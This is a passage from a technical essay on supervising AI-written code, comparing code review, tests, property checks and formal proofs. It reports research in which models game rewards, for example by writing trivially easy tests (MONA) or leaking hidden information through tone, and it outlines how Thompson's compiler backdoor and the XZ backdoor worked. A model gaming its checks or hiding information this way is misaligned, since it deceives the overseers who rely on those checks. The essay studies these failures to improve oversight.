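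*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence for code. The researchers trained a model that writes out its reasoning before each program, and they rewarded good reasoning only if the program also passed every test. The model's average score on coding benchmarks was 50.4 before training, 54.9 after training on test results alone and 58.5 with the extra reward. In one example, the model trained on tests alone wrote a check for perfect squares that didn't handle negative numbers. The program passed the basic tests but failed a more thorough set. The extra reward was for the reasoning written before the program, so this result supports supervising reasoning more directly than it supports reviewing source code.

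These studies also applied process supervision by grading the model's own reasoning, whereas the process-trained model in the 2022 experiment imitated human solutions. That difference may explain why final results improved.

A written explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) cut a small model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed its confidence in its final answer. After outcome training, the reasoning mattered less than before on 19 of 40 tasks. Source code has an advantage here because the computer follows it to get the result. B's answers, for example, come from its list of years.

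### Code that is long or misleading

That advantage matters little if nobody can read the program properly. In *Agentic Code Review*, Addy Osmani cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As their teams went from low to high use of AI, the median review duration rose by 441.5%. This is weak evidence that AI caused the increase, since other things may have changed in those teams at the same time, but it fits the common complaint that models write code faster than people can check it.

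Ought deals with length by dividing a task into parts that make sense on their own, so that a reviewer can check each part separately. Models may not keep to this division without pressure to do so. Ought concedes that optimising a whole system for one measure almost always improves that measure, but that the parts soon lose their separate meanings. Reviewers can counter this by rejecting code they don't understand. Uesato and colleagues likewise expect process feedback to favour steps that people can follow.

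Short code can mislead too. Suppose C had the comment "century years are not leap years" beside its exception for 1900. A hurried reviewer might read the comment, remember roughly the same rule and approve the program. A test for 2100 would fail regardless of the comment.

### Code that differs from what runs

Even a reviewer who understands every line has checked only the source. A compiler translates source code into the instructions that the computer runs, and Ken Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how it can add something on the way. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the attack in steps:

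1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it recognises the source of the login program and inserts code that accepts a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this.
2. The attacker adds a second change, which recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both changes.
3. The attacker compiles this version, installs it, and deletes both changes from the source.

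From then on, the installed compiler puts both changes back whenever someone uses it to compile the clean source. The login program still accepts the secret password, with "no trace in source anywhere". Tests run the altered login program, but they reveal the problem only if a tester happens to try that password.

In his doctoral dissertation, David A. Wheeler proposes a defence against Thompson's attack: compile the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source again. Under suitable conditions the output should match the installed compiler bit for bit, so a difference is a warning. A model that only submits a function can't carry out Thompson's attack, but coding agents often have more access. The one in Xiaomi's pytest case used its access to install other software.

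An attack on XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools for Linux, shows how hard it can be to find changes made outside the source code that reviewers read. The developer Andres Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that someone had planted a backdoor in two releases. It altered the server for ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, on systems where that server loads the XZ library. The line that started the attack was in the release archives but not in the repository where developers read the source. During the build, that line ran a hidden script, which unpacked the rest of the backdoor from compressed files stored in the repository as test data.

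Freund had noticed that ssh logins were using a lot of processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems. With the backdoor installed, a login attempt by a nonexistent user took 0.807 seconds instead of 0.299. The server refused the login with the same message in both cases, so a test that compared only the output would have passed. Freund then traced where the program's execution changed and examined the injected code. Neither code review nor routine testing caught the backdoor before the two releases went out, but most of the Linux distributions that adopted those releases did so only in pre-release versions.

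## Whether source code counts as process or as outcome

The XZ attack exploited a difference between the source that developers read and the program that computers ran. Source code is one stage in a sequence in which someone reasons about a problem and writes the code, a computer runs it, and people use the results. Those who call code review process supervision are comparing the source with the stages after it, while those who call it outcome supervision are comparing it with the reasoning that came before. On the third view, each side is right about some tasks.

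### When the program is the reasoning

Suppose someone asks a model whether 2100 is a leap year, and the model writes a short program, runs it and reports the result. The person wanted only the answer, "no", and may never see the program. The program is the reasoning behind that answer, so a reviewer who reads it is supervising process, as a teacher does when marking the steps of a math problem.

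Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general method they called program-aided language models, described in *PAL*. They showed a model a few problems solved by short Python programs, without giving the final answers. The model then wrote a program for each new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it to get the answer. For a question about someone who has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program stores the three numbers, multiplies five by three and subtracts the result from 23.

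On the set of school math problems that Uesato and colleagues also used, the model got 72.0% right when it wrote programs and 65.6% when it reasoned in English. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. The model still got about 61% right with programs, but only a little over 20% in English. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the English reasoning was nearly the same for large numbers as for small ones, so the main problem was arithmetic.

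Reading a program helps even when its output is correct. Program C correctly returns yes for 2024, but someone who reads it still finds the faulty step, as the raters did in the face-mask problem.

### When the program is the product

If the task is to deliver a leap-year function, the code is the outcome, which both tests and review judge, and the process is the model's reasoning and actions that led to it. Researchers who train coding agents often use "process" this way. For example, *The Verification Horizon* describes a monitor that watches the agent's behaviour because test rewards can come to accept "process-invalid solutions".

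*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) shows that tests of the final code can miss flaws in the process that produced it. Developers often train a coding agent to imitate a stronger model's trajectories, keeping only those whose final repair passes the tests. The agent then learns every step in them, including the bad ones. In one such collection, 7.6% of the kept trajectories from one stronger model and 9.3% from another had passed the tests by accident, after using all 100 allowed turns without finishing normally.

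The researchers' alternative uses the repair that a human developer wrote for the same bug. Language models work backwards from it to a list of facts an agent would have to discover and tasks it would have to complete, and record which items depend on which. Each step in a new trajectory then gets a score:

step score = items newly established / items available to establish.

An item is available once everything it depends on is in place. A step scores zero if it establishes an item too early, for example by editing the code before finding the cause of the bug. The researchers used these scores to build about 1,800 short trajectories that also passed the tests. Agents trained on them solved up to 10.8 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than agents trained on trajectories filtered by tests alone, at about 15% lower cost per task.

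The leap-year function is the result of one process, its development, and the description of another, the computation its lines carry out when it runs. Osterweil's 1987 paper *Software Processes Are Software Too* distinguishes a process from its description. A program is a fixed description of many possible runs, just as a recipe describes the process of cooking a dish. Osterweil added that developing software is a process too, and proposed writing programs to describe it.

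### The order from reasoning to effects

For the leap-year function, the whole sequence might look like this:

1. Reasoning: the model recalls that most century years are not leap years.
2. Actions: it opens files, runs commands and edits the code.
3. Source: the text of the function.
4. Behaviour: the function's answer for each year.
5. Effects in use: a bank's payments go out on the right days in 2100.

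Each stage is an outcome of the stages before it and part of the process for those after it. Uesato and colleagues' experiment covered only reasoning steps, but they say in a footnote that feedback on any sequence of actions can range from outcome-based, which depends on the results, to process-based, which depends on each individual action.

What counts as the outcome depends on how the task is described. If a bank asks for payments that go out on time, even the code's behaviour is only an intermediate stage. In the benchmark *Multi-step SWE* (2026), coding agents start each new step from the code they have already written. Each step has its own tests, which run on a copy of the agent's workspace. The code that passes at step 3 is therefore the outcome of that step and part of the process for step 4. Most of the checks also retest behaviour from earlier steps, so an agent generally can't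 pass if it breaks its previous work.

Evidence about "process supervision" therefore doesn't automatically apply to everything called by that name. The 2022 experiment on school mathematics is most relevant to reviewing a program that a model wrote to answer a single question. When the function itself is what someone wants, the closest equivalent to process supervision is feedback on the model's reasoning and actions.

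### What relabelling leaves unsettled

The four tests accept C and a competent reviewer rejects it, whatever anyone calls the two checks. Relabelling therefore settles the argument about words but leaves open which check to trust.

Code review still differs from unit testing in that its verdict depends on the program's text. Renaming a variable or deleting a comment can change the verdict even if the program behaves exactly as before. Such an edit would not change a test result, which depends only on what the program does with the sampled inputs.

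It also matters whether someone judges a step on its merits or by what followed. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision as a setting in which the learner may see everything that happened at each step, but only the final outcome carries information about which steps were valid. Showing a learner the source code is therefore not enough for process supervision, because someone or something has to judge its parts.

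Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who rates reasoning steps may be judging the steps themselves or relying on how they turned out, so even labels on individual parts of a solution can mislead.

### Line labels that come from tests

Training a model to grade individual lines of code looks like process supervision. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, trained such a grader because a single pass or fail at the end tells a learner little about where a program went wrong. They got the labels automatically:

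1. Take a program that a model has written and cut it off after the middle line.
2. Have the model write up to 20 different endings, and run each completed program on the tests.
3. If any of them passes every test, label the lines so far as correct and move the cut later. Otherwise, move it earlier.
4. Repeat until the first line that no ending could rescue is found. That line and all later ones get the label "incorrect".

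This is a binary search, so even a program of 1,000 lines needs only about ten cuts. Here is C again, spread over four lines:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 1900:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

With the original four tests, the whole program passes and every line gets a good label. If someone adds a test for 2100, the program fails. The first three lines keep their good labels, because the model could still follow them with A's formula and produce a correct program. The last line now gets a bad label, although its text hasn't changed. With either set of tests, the special case for 1900 gets a good label, though a reviewer would probably object to it.

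Dai and colleagues compare their labels to a "hard" estimate of value (the prospect of success from a given point). They wanted the labels to provide more frequent feedback, not to replace review. They think checking intermediate steps matters less for code than for mathematics, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass several tests. One model solved 27.5% of a set of coding problems after training on test results alone and 30.1% when the line grader was added.

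A comment doesn't change how easy a program is to complete, so comments inherited good labels, and models could collect reward by writing more of them. To prevent this, Dai and colleagues had to label comments as neutral and divide the reward by the number of lines.

In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with correct programs and had a model change one line at a time, sometimes changing what the line did and sometimes only how it was written. They labeled a changed line positive if the program still passed its tests. This method can label an incorrect line positive. For example, changing the 400 in A to 500 produces a program that passes all four leap-year tests but gives the wrong answer for 2400.

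Ye and colleagues had the same difficulty. Each of their training problems came with three tests, and some faulty lines passed all three, so they used language models to write more. This counts against the assumption that wrong code rarely passes, at least when there are so few tests. Training with their line grader still produced better programs than training on outcomes alone, especially on complex tasks.

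*RM-RF* (2026) describes labels made by running altered lines as a way to score the "thought process" of code generation. That is misleading, because tests determine the label each line gets. Yu and colleagues regard this reliance on tests as a strength, and argue that process supervision should be based on signals that can be verified by running the code rather than on a trained model's judgement.

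### Judging a part on its own

Running code can also be a way to judge a step on its own merits. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat each function in a program as a step, since code has no standard unit that corresponds to a line of mathematical reasoning. To label a function written by the model, they put it into a reference program whose other functions are all correct, then run unit tests written for that function. The label therefore doesn't depend on whether the model got the rest of the program right.

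So the two differences that survive relabelling are independent of each other:

| | Step judged on its own | Step judged by what followed |
|---|---|---|
| By reading | A reviewer decides whether a line is right | A reviewer defers to how the program turned out |
| By running | Nechnech and colleagues test one function among correct ones | Dai and colleagues see whether any ending passes |

Each of three training sets contained more than a thousand cases in which the whole program passed its tests but one of its functions failed its own tests. One model solved 12.8% of a hard set of problems when its training data included these cases, compared with 11.5% when it didn't. Training on whole-program results alone also gave 11.5%.

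In another experiment, a model reviewer replaced the function tests. It agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the functions that failed but on only 52.2% of those that passed, and training on its labels gave worse results. Although the reviewer judged each function directly, it was a poor guide because it rejected nearly half of the working ones. Other model reviewers may do better.

*FunPRM* (2026) also uses functions as steps, but it estimates the score of a partial program from possible ways to finish it. These estimates are noisy, so the method corrects them with test results for finished programs.

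### When judging by consequences causes trouble

The best direct comparison of the two ways of judging steps comes from mathematics. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained graders on step labels from different sources. They measured how well each grader found the first wrong step in a solution, or recognised that there was none, and how well it picked the best of eight solutions, as judged by the final answer.

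| Source of step labels | Finding the first wrong step (score out of 100) | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|
| Whether endings reached the right answer | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A model that read each step | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People who read each step | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Labels based on how solutions ended were the worst for finding errors but slightly better than the others for picking right answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a right one, so what follows a step is a noisy guide to whether the step was right. The human labels covered a different, smaller set of solutions, but the other two sets of labels covered the same solutions as each other.

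*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* gives a theoretical case for judging steps by their consequences. It proves that a step's advantage can serve as an optimal reward for that step. The advantage is how much the step raises the expected final reward, compared with what the model would do on average from the same point. If the final reward is the right one, scoring steps this way loses nothing. But if the tests accept C, the advantage favours steps that lead to C as much as steps that lead to A.

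Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) show in *MONA* how this can go wrong over more than one step. In their experiment, a model read a description of a programming problem, wrote tests for it, and then wrote a program. Another model graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The program's grade was the share of the first model's tests that it passed.

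Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later success. The model learned to write tests that were correct but easy to pass, for example by making every expected output the same. In the leap-year case, it might test only 2021, 2022 and 2023, so a program that always returns "no" would pass. The model earned high rewards, but its programs did badly on held-out tests.

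The researchers then trained each step only on its own grade, so writing easy tests didn't increase the model's reward. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the held-out tests. This change in training didn't require anyone to notice that the tests were too easy.

Another of their experiments shows that the source of the grade matters. A model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. When they graded the summary by having a fixed copy of a model make the decision and checking the result, the summaries began to hint at nationality through their tone, even though training still treated each step separately.

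Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval of a step not depend on its observed consequences, and note that this excludes several automatic ways of labelling steps. It would also exclude Dai and colleagues' labels. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) says that the protection may weaken as approval depends more on achieved outcomes, until the method amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

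The method doesn't protect against a model that copies expected answers into its program, because writing B takes only one step. It can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

### What source, behaviour and tests determine

A program's source determines its behaviour on every input if the program always runs with the same interpreter and libraries, and if anything it takes from outside, such as the time or a random number, counts as part of its input. Otherwise, the same source can behave differently on the same input. For example, `7 / 2` gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3, and Thompson's attack worked by changing the compiler.

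Behaviour on every input does not determine the source. For example, the 400 in A can be replaced with 16:

```python
return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 16 == 0)
```

This gives the same answer as A for every year, because a number divisible by 100 is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. Someone who knew the answers for all years still couldn't tell which formula had produced them. A finite set of tests usually determines even less, as A, B and C show.

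Reviewers also can't determine from the source code alone how the model arrived at it, because an agent that copied a known fix can submit the same code as one that worked out the fix itself.

Information theory gives a precise version of this ordering. Because the source fixes the behaviour, and the behaviour fixes the results of any chosen tests, the data processing inequality applies. For any question Q about the program,

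I(Q; test results) ≤ I(Q; behaviour) ≤ I(Q; source),

where I(Q; X) is the average amount of information, in bits, that X provides about the answer to Q. Four yes-or-no results can provide at most 4 bits, and a single pass or fail at most 1. If a quarter of attempts pass, the verdict on an attempt provides at most about 0.81 bits on average. A's formula takes up 378 bits, though many of them have no bearing on leap years.

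But the inequality covers only the information in the source, which a reader may be unable to extract. A reviewer could easily mistake the 16 for a typo and reject a correct program. A computer can check almost instantly that the two formulas agree for every year up to 9999. If the environment is fixed, the source already determines those results, but they would still be very useful to the reviewer.

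## When passing tests guarantees what a reader would check

Comparing a program with A for every year up to 9999 leaves a reviewer nothing to check about its answers in that range. The comparison would expose a wrong answer whether the program uses a formula, a list of years or a method that nobody can follow. It is conclusive because its oracle rejects every wrong result and its inputs cover every case.

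Tests can meet either requirement without the other. For example, a weak oracle for the leap-year function might check only that the function answers "no" for years not divisible by 4.

| | Every year from 1 to 9999 | Only some years |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle rejects every wrong answer | Compare with A for all 9,999 years. Only a correct program passes. | Run the four original tests. B and C pass. |
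| Oracle accepts some wrong answers | Apply the weak oracle to all 9,999 years. B and C pass. | Apply the weak oracle to 100 random years. A program whose only error is a yes for 2023 passes 99% of the time. |

### Trying every input

The simplest way to cover every case is to test every possible input. A 32-bit argument has about 4.3 billion possible values, and at ten million runs a second a computer gets through them in about 7 minutes. Two such arguments have 2^64 combinations, which would take about 58,000 years at the same speed. Many functions take even larger inputs, such as text, so exhaustive testing is practical only for small parts of a program.

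Where testing every input is practical, special-casing can't make the answers wrong. If B's list held all 2,424 leap years up to 9999, B would be right for every year in that range, and a reviewer could object only to the length of the list or to how B handles the year 10000.

This assumes that the program treats the same input the same way each time. A program that counted its own runs could answer correctly 4.3 billion times and then change its behaviour. To rule that out, someone has to read the source or run the program where it can't store anything between runs.

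### Reading one fact and testing the rest

A reader can sometimes reduce an endless list of inputs to a short one. A uses only the year's remainders after division by 4, 100 and 400. All three numbers divide 400, so years with the same remainder after division by 400 must get the same answer. Any 400 consecutive years include each of those remainders once, so if A passes tests for 400 consecutive years, it is right for every year.

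This requires less of the reader than sorting the years into A's four groups, because the reader doesn't have to know why century years are special, or even what the function is for. Since 16 also divides 400, the same 400 tests prove that the version of A with 16 is correct too.

C doesn't qualify, because it compares the year with 1900. The 400 tests would expose C anyway, but they can miss a close relative of it:

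```python
return year % 4 == 0 and year not in (2100, 2200, 2300)
```

This program is right for every year from 2001 to 2400 and wrong for 2500. Passing tests on those 400 years proves that a program is right for 2500 only if someone has established that it can't treat 2500 differently from 2100.

A programmer can also build that fact in by always calling the function with `2000 + year % 400`. The function then receives only 400 different inputs, so 400 tests cover every input whatever the function does, and the reviewer only has to read the one line that converts the year.

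Passing tests can also prove that some arithmetic programs are correct. A polynomial is a formula that only adds, subtracts and multiplies, and its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any term, so x²y has degree 3. Two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most 10, give the same result for at most 10 inputs. So if a program's output and the correct answer are both such polynomials, correct results on eleven different inputs prove that the program is correct on every input.

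With several variables, certainty takes many more tests, but a few random ones come very close. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma covers a program and a correct answer that are both polynomials of degree at most d. If they differ at all, and the tester draws each variable independently from s possible values, then

chance that they agree on one test ≤ d / s.

With degree 10 and values drawn from 1 to 1,000,000, a wrong program has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing one test and at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of passing two. Without the fact about degree, two passes would rule out only failure rates above 78%, at the usual 95% confidence. The difference arises because a low-degree polynomial that is wrong anywhere is wrong almost everywhere, so it can't be slightly wrong in the way C is.

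The degree usually comes from the source code. If the code has no loops and only adds, subtracts and multiplies, each multiplication can at most double the degree, so a function with three multiplications has degree 8 or less. The guarantee also requires exact arithmetic, without rounding or overflow.

The lemma originated in software testing. DeMillo and Lipton published a version in *A Probabilistic Remark on Algebraic Program Testing* (1978), a year before Schwartz and Zippel each presented theirs at a single conference. According to *The curious history of the Schwartz Zippel lemma* (2009), the versions are hard to compare directly, partly because Zippel limited the degree of each variable separately.

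### What makes a set of tests adequate

The examples above are exceptions to Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 statement that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never their absence". In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart worked out what such exceptions have in common and proved that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors.

Their theorem concerns rules for selecting tests, such as "take one year from each of A's four groups". In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May summarise the two properties the theorem requires of a rule. A rule is reliable for a program if the program passes either all the test sets that fit the rule or none of them. It is valid if every error in the program shows up in at least one of those sets. If a rule has both properties, passing one set shows that the program has no errors, because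 the program must then pass every set that fits the rule, and at least one of them would have exposed any error.

The four-group rule is valid for C because a set containing 2100 exposes the error, but it isn't reliable because a set with 1900 as its century year doesn't. A rule that always picks the original four years is reliable for C, since only one set fits it, but it isn't valid. Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that every rule has at least one of the two properties for any given program, so the difficulty is getting both.

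Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule has both properties for all programs, for reasons similar to those behind Rice's theorem. Goodenough and Gerhart's result therefore helps only when someone can show that a rule is reliable for the program at hand, as they can for A by reading the formula.

Zhu and colleagues recount that researchers then turned to rules testers can apply. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement, branch coverage requires them to take every decision both ways, and path coverage requires them to follow every route through the program. Goodenough and Gerhart had already given examples in which covering every statement or path isn't enough, and the four-line version of C is another. The test for 1900 takes the early exit and the other three tests reach the last line, so the four tests achieve full coverage by all three measures, and C passes them.

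Mutation testing does better here. The tester makes small changes to a program and counts how many the tests catch. The four tests miss the change from 400 to 500 in A, so the tester should add a year such as 2400. They also miss the change to 16, but no test could catch that one because the changed program is still correct. It takes a reader or a proof to determine whether a missed change is harmless or reveals a gap in the tests.

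In *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), who helped develop mutation testing, explicitly assumed that the program being tested is not "pathological". They looked for finite test data such that any non-pathological program that gives the right results on that data is right on every input. The assumption is reasonable for a competent programmer who is trying to solve the task. B is pathological in this sense, and reading it is the quickest way to find that out.

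### Properties that replace stored answers

Exhaustive and random tests both need a huge number of correct answers. Property-based tests replace those answers with a rule that the program must satisfy. Claessen and Hughes introduced QuickCheck, which made the method popular, for Haskell in 2000.

How much the rule proves depends on which wrong results it lets through. For a function that sorts a list of numbers, "the result is in order" sounds like the whole task, but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it. "The result is a rearrangement of the input" isn't enough either, because a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies that. Together the two rules are complete, since a collection of numbers can be put in order in only one way. In Python, the check takes three lines:

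```python
def acceptable(before, after):
    ordered = all(a <= b for a, b in zip(after, after[1:]))
    return ordered and Counter(before) == Counter(after)
```

`Counter` counts how often each value occurs. The tester has to keep a separate copy of the input for `before`, or a function could pass by emptying the list it was given and returning an empty list. If the items are records sorted by one field, such as people sorted by age, several orders can satisfy both rules, so the specification needs a rule on whether people of the same age must stay in their original order.

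We are better off here than we were with leap years. The oracle rejects every wrong result, needs no reference program, and can be checked by a person in a minute even if the sorting program runs to hundreds of lines. But the tool still tests only a sample of the possible lists.

Checking that each year gets the same answer as the year 400 later is a weak test for two reasons. First, random sampling can easily miss a violation. The years 1 to 9999 contain 9,599 pairs of years 400 apart, and C breaks the rule only on the pairs starting at 1500 and 1900, so 100 random comparisons miss both about 98% of the time. Second, a wrong program can follow the rule everywhere. A program that returns yes for every year divisible by 4 does so, though it is wrong about 75 century years. Adding the right answers for 400 consecutive years fixes this second weakness, because those answers and the rule together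 determine the answer for every other year. But sampling still can't establish that a program follows the rule everywhere, whereas someone who reads A can see that it does.

In recent work, models write the properties. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) used an agent to look for bugs in Python packages. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tried two such test writers on ten larger programs, including databases, compilers and deep learning libraries. Most of these programs take text in their own language, such as database queries, so even generating valid inputs is hard.

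The researchers filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports others had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the rest and fixed 23. So models can write properties good enough to find real errors in widely used software. The coverage results were more mixed. Fuzzers, which generate large numbers of test inputs, reached more of the code in the compilers and the database PostgreSQL when built for that kind of program, but less of the code in the deep learning library PyTorch. Naziri and colleagues suggest using mature fuzzers to generate the inputs and properties written by models to check the results.

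### Proof for every input

Unit tests check a sample of inputs, but a machine-checked proof covers every input the specification allows. Someone writes the specification in a formal language, usually as a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. The programmer or model supplies a program and a proof that the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does, and another program checks the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, requires the model to produce the program, specification and proof. If the proof checker is sound, a reader only has to check that the specification describes what the program should do.

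Here is B in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method IsLeap(year: int) returns (r: bool)
  ensures year % 4 != 0 ==> !r
{
  r := year == 2000 || year == 2024;
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition, which requires the result to be no whenever 4 doesn't divide the year. B satisfies this for every whole number, so the verifier accepts B, and it would also accept C. The verifier would reject both if the postcondition were the full Gregorian rule. But that postcondition would be A's own formula, so checking it would take the same work as reviewing A. Proof saves a reader the most work when the specification is much simpler than the program, as with sorting.

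Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Langley (2026) reports in *We have proof automation now* that the engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C code. Langley argues that models change this, because once the statement to be proved is right, all that matters in principle is that a proof exists, so a model can keep trying different proofs until the checker accepts one.

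Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean, a language for writing proofs. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what they can prove today. The problems that the researchers found with the specifications are more lasting. In a sample of the successes that they inspected, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. One specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates allowed an empty list as the result. When a specification was weak, the models sometimes gave a trivial solution that satisfied it.

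### Proofs of too little

When models also write the specifications, the share of programs a verifier accepts can be almost meaningless. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code and the verifier checks it. On a set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition. The verifier had proved, for example, that these programs always finish, but nothing general about whether their answers were right. The researchers blame the measure rather than the earlier system, whose instructions to the model never asked for a postcondition.

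Their own system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a condition defined in a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 14.8% on another. Faulty tests or tools could explain some of these failures, but a condition can also be too weak to rule out wrong programs. In the researchers' example, the task is to find the largest number in a list, but the condition, called `MaxCorrect`, only requires the result to be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 provably satisfies `MaxCorrect`. A reader who trusts the name will miss this, just as a reader could miss C's error by trusting a comment.

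A specification can also allow wrong outputs and exclude valid inputs at the same time. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes one in which the verifier found nothing wrong. A model wrote it for a function that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition lets a lowercase letter become any capital letter, so "a" can become "Q", and it allows any result for every other input. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the function should handle.

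A specification that repeats the code's errors may be a greater danger than one that is too weak. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined cases in which a model's specification let incorrect code pass verification. For each of the three models studied, the code had misled the model in more than half of these cases, and for GPT-5.5 the share was 82%. A model would make this mistake if it read C and then wrote "divisible by 4, except 1900" as the specification. The proof would succeed, but it would show only that C matches a description of its own behavior.

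Ordinary tests are a good defence because a tester can run them against the specification instead of the program. *Verified but Vacuous* recommends turning the postcondition into a program and checking that it accepts right results and rejects wrong ones. `MaxCorrect` fails this check when the result tried is 0 for the list above. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used a similar check on 110 programs. The verifier tried to prove statements that should be false, and the model had to try again if a proof succeeded. In this study, the original tests reliably exposed the incorrect and incomplete specifications. However, a tester who never thinks of 2100 will leave it out of these tests too.

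### Seventeen million lines that nobody read

A recent mathematical proof shows how much reading a checker can replace. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) reported in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it came without a paper, only as source code in Lean. At ten lines a minute, a person would need about 14 years of full-time work to read its 17 million lines.

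Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
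4. The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted every step.

Only the first of these needed people to read mathematics. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project it came from. Because the statement was written before the proof existed, nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof. A held-out test has the same advantage over a test the model wrote for itself.

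A reader also has to trust the checkers. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) acknowledges that Lean's official checker had errors, which came to light in August 2026. Lean now comes with several others, including con-leche, which has its own machine-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. A second version in another programming language guards against errors in the compiler, much as Wheeler's second compiler guards against Thompson's attack. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) records that one independent checker verified the whole proof in under 28 minutes, and confirms that the proof rests on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

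Reading the statement is not always easy. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is wrong. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip is harmless because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it will compile. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is much worse, since the checker will accept a proof of the wrong statement.

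The code may also prove something else that is true and useful. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For one conjecture, open since 1960, the headline theorem in the code is a corollary from the paper.

Even a statement written in good faith can be too long to check comfortably. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. To know what the code proves, a reader must check about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, but this is a little circular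 because the proof depends on those definitions.

I would expect most software to be closer to this case than to the Riemann hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis has a short statement that mathematicians have studied for more than 160 years. The Django page has a user's complaint instead, and a full specification of what the page should display would have to describe much of Django.

### What is left for a reader

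A complete specification of a function's outputs doesn't cover what else the program does. For example, a proof about the ssh server's messages would have missed the XZ backdoor. Formal specifications can also cover running time or which files a program may touch, but only if someone thinks to include them, whereas a person reading the code can notice that it uploads data even if the specification doesn't forbid uploads.

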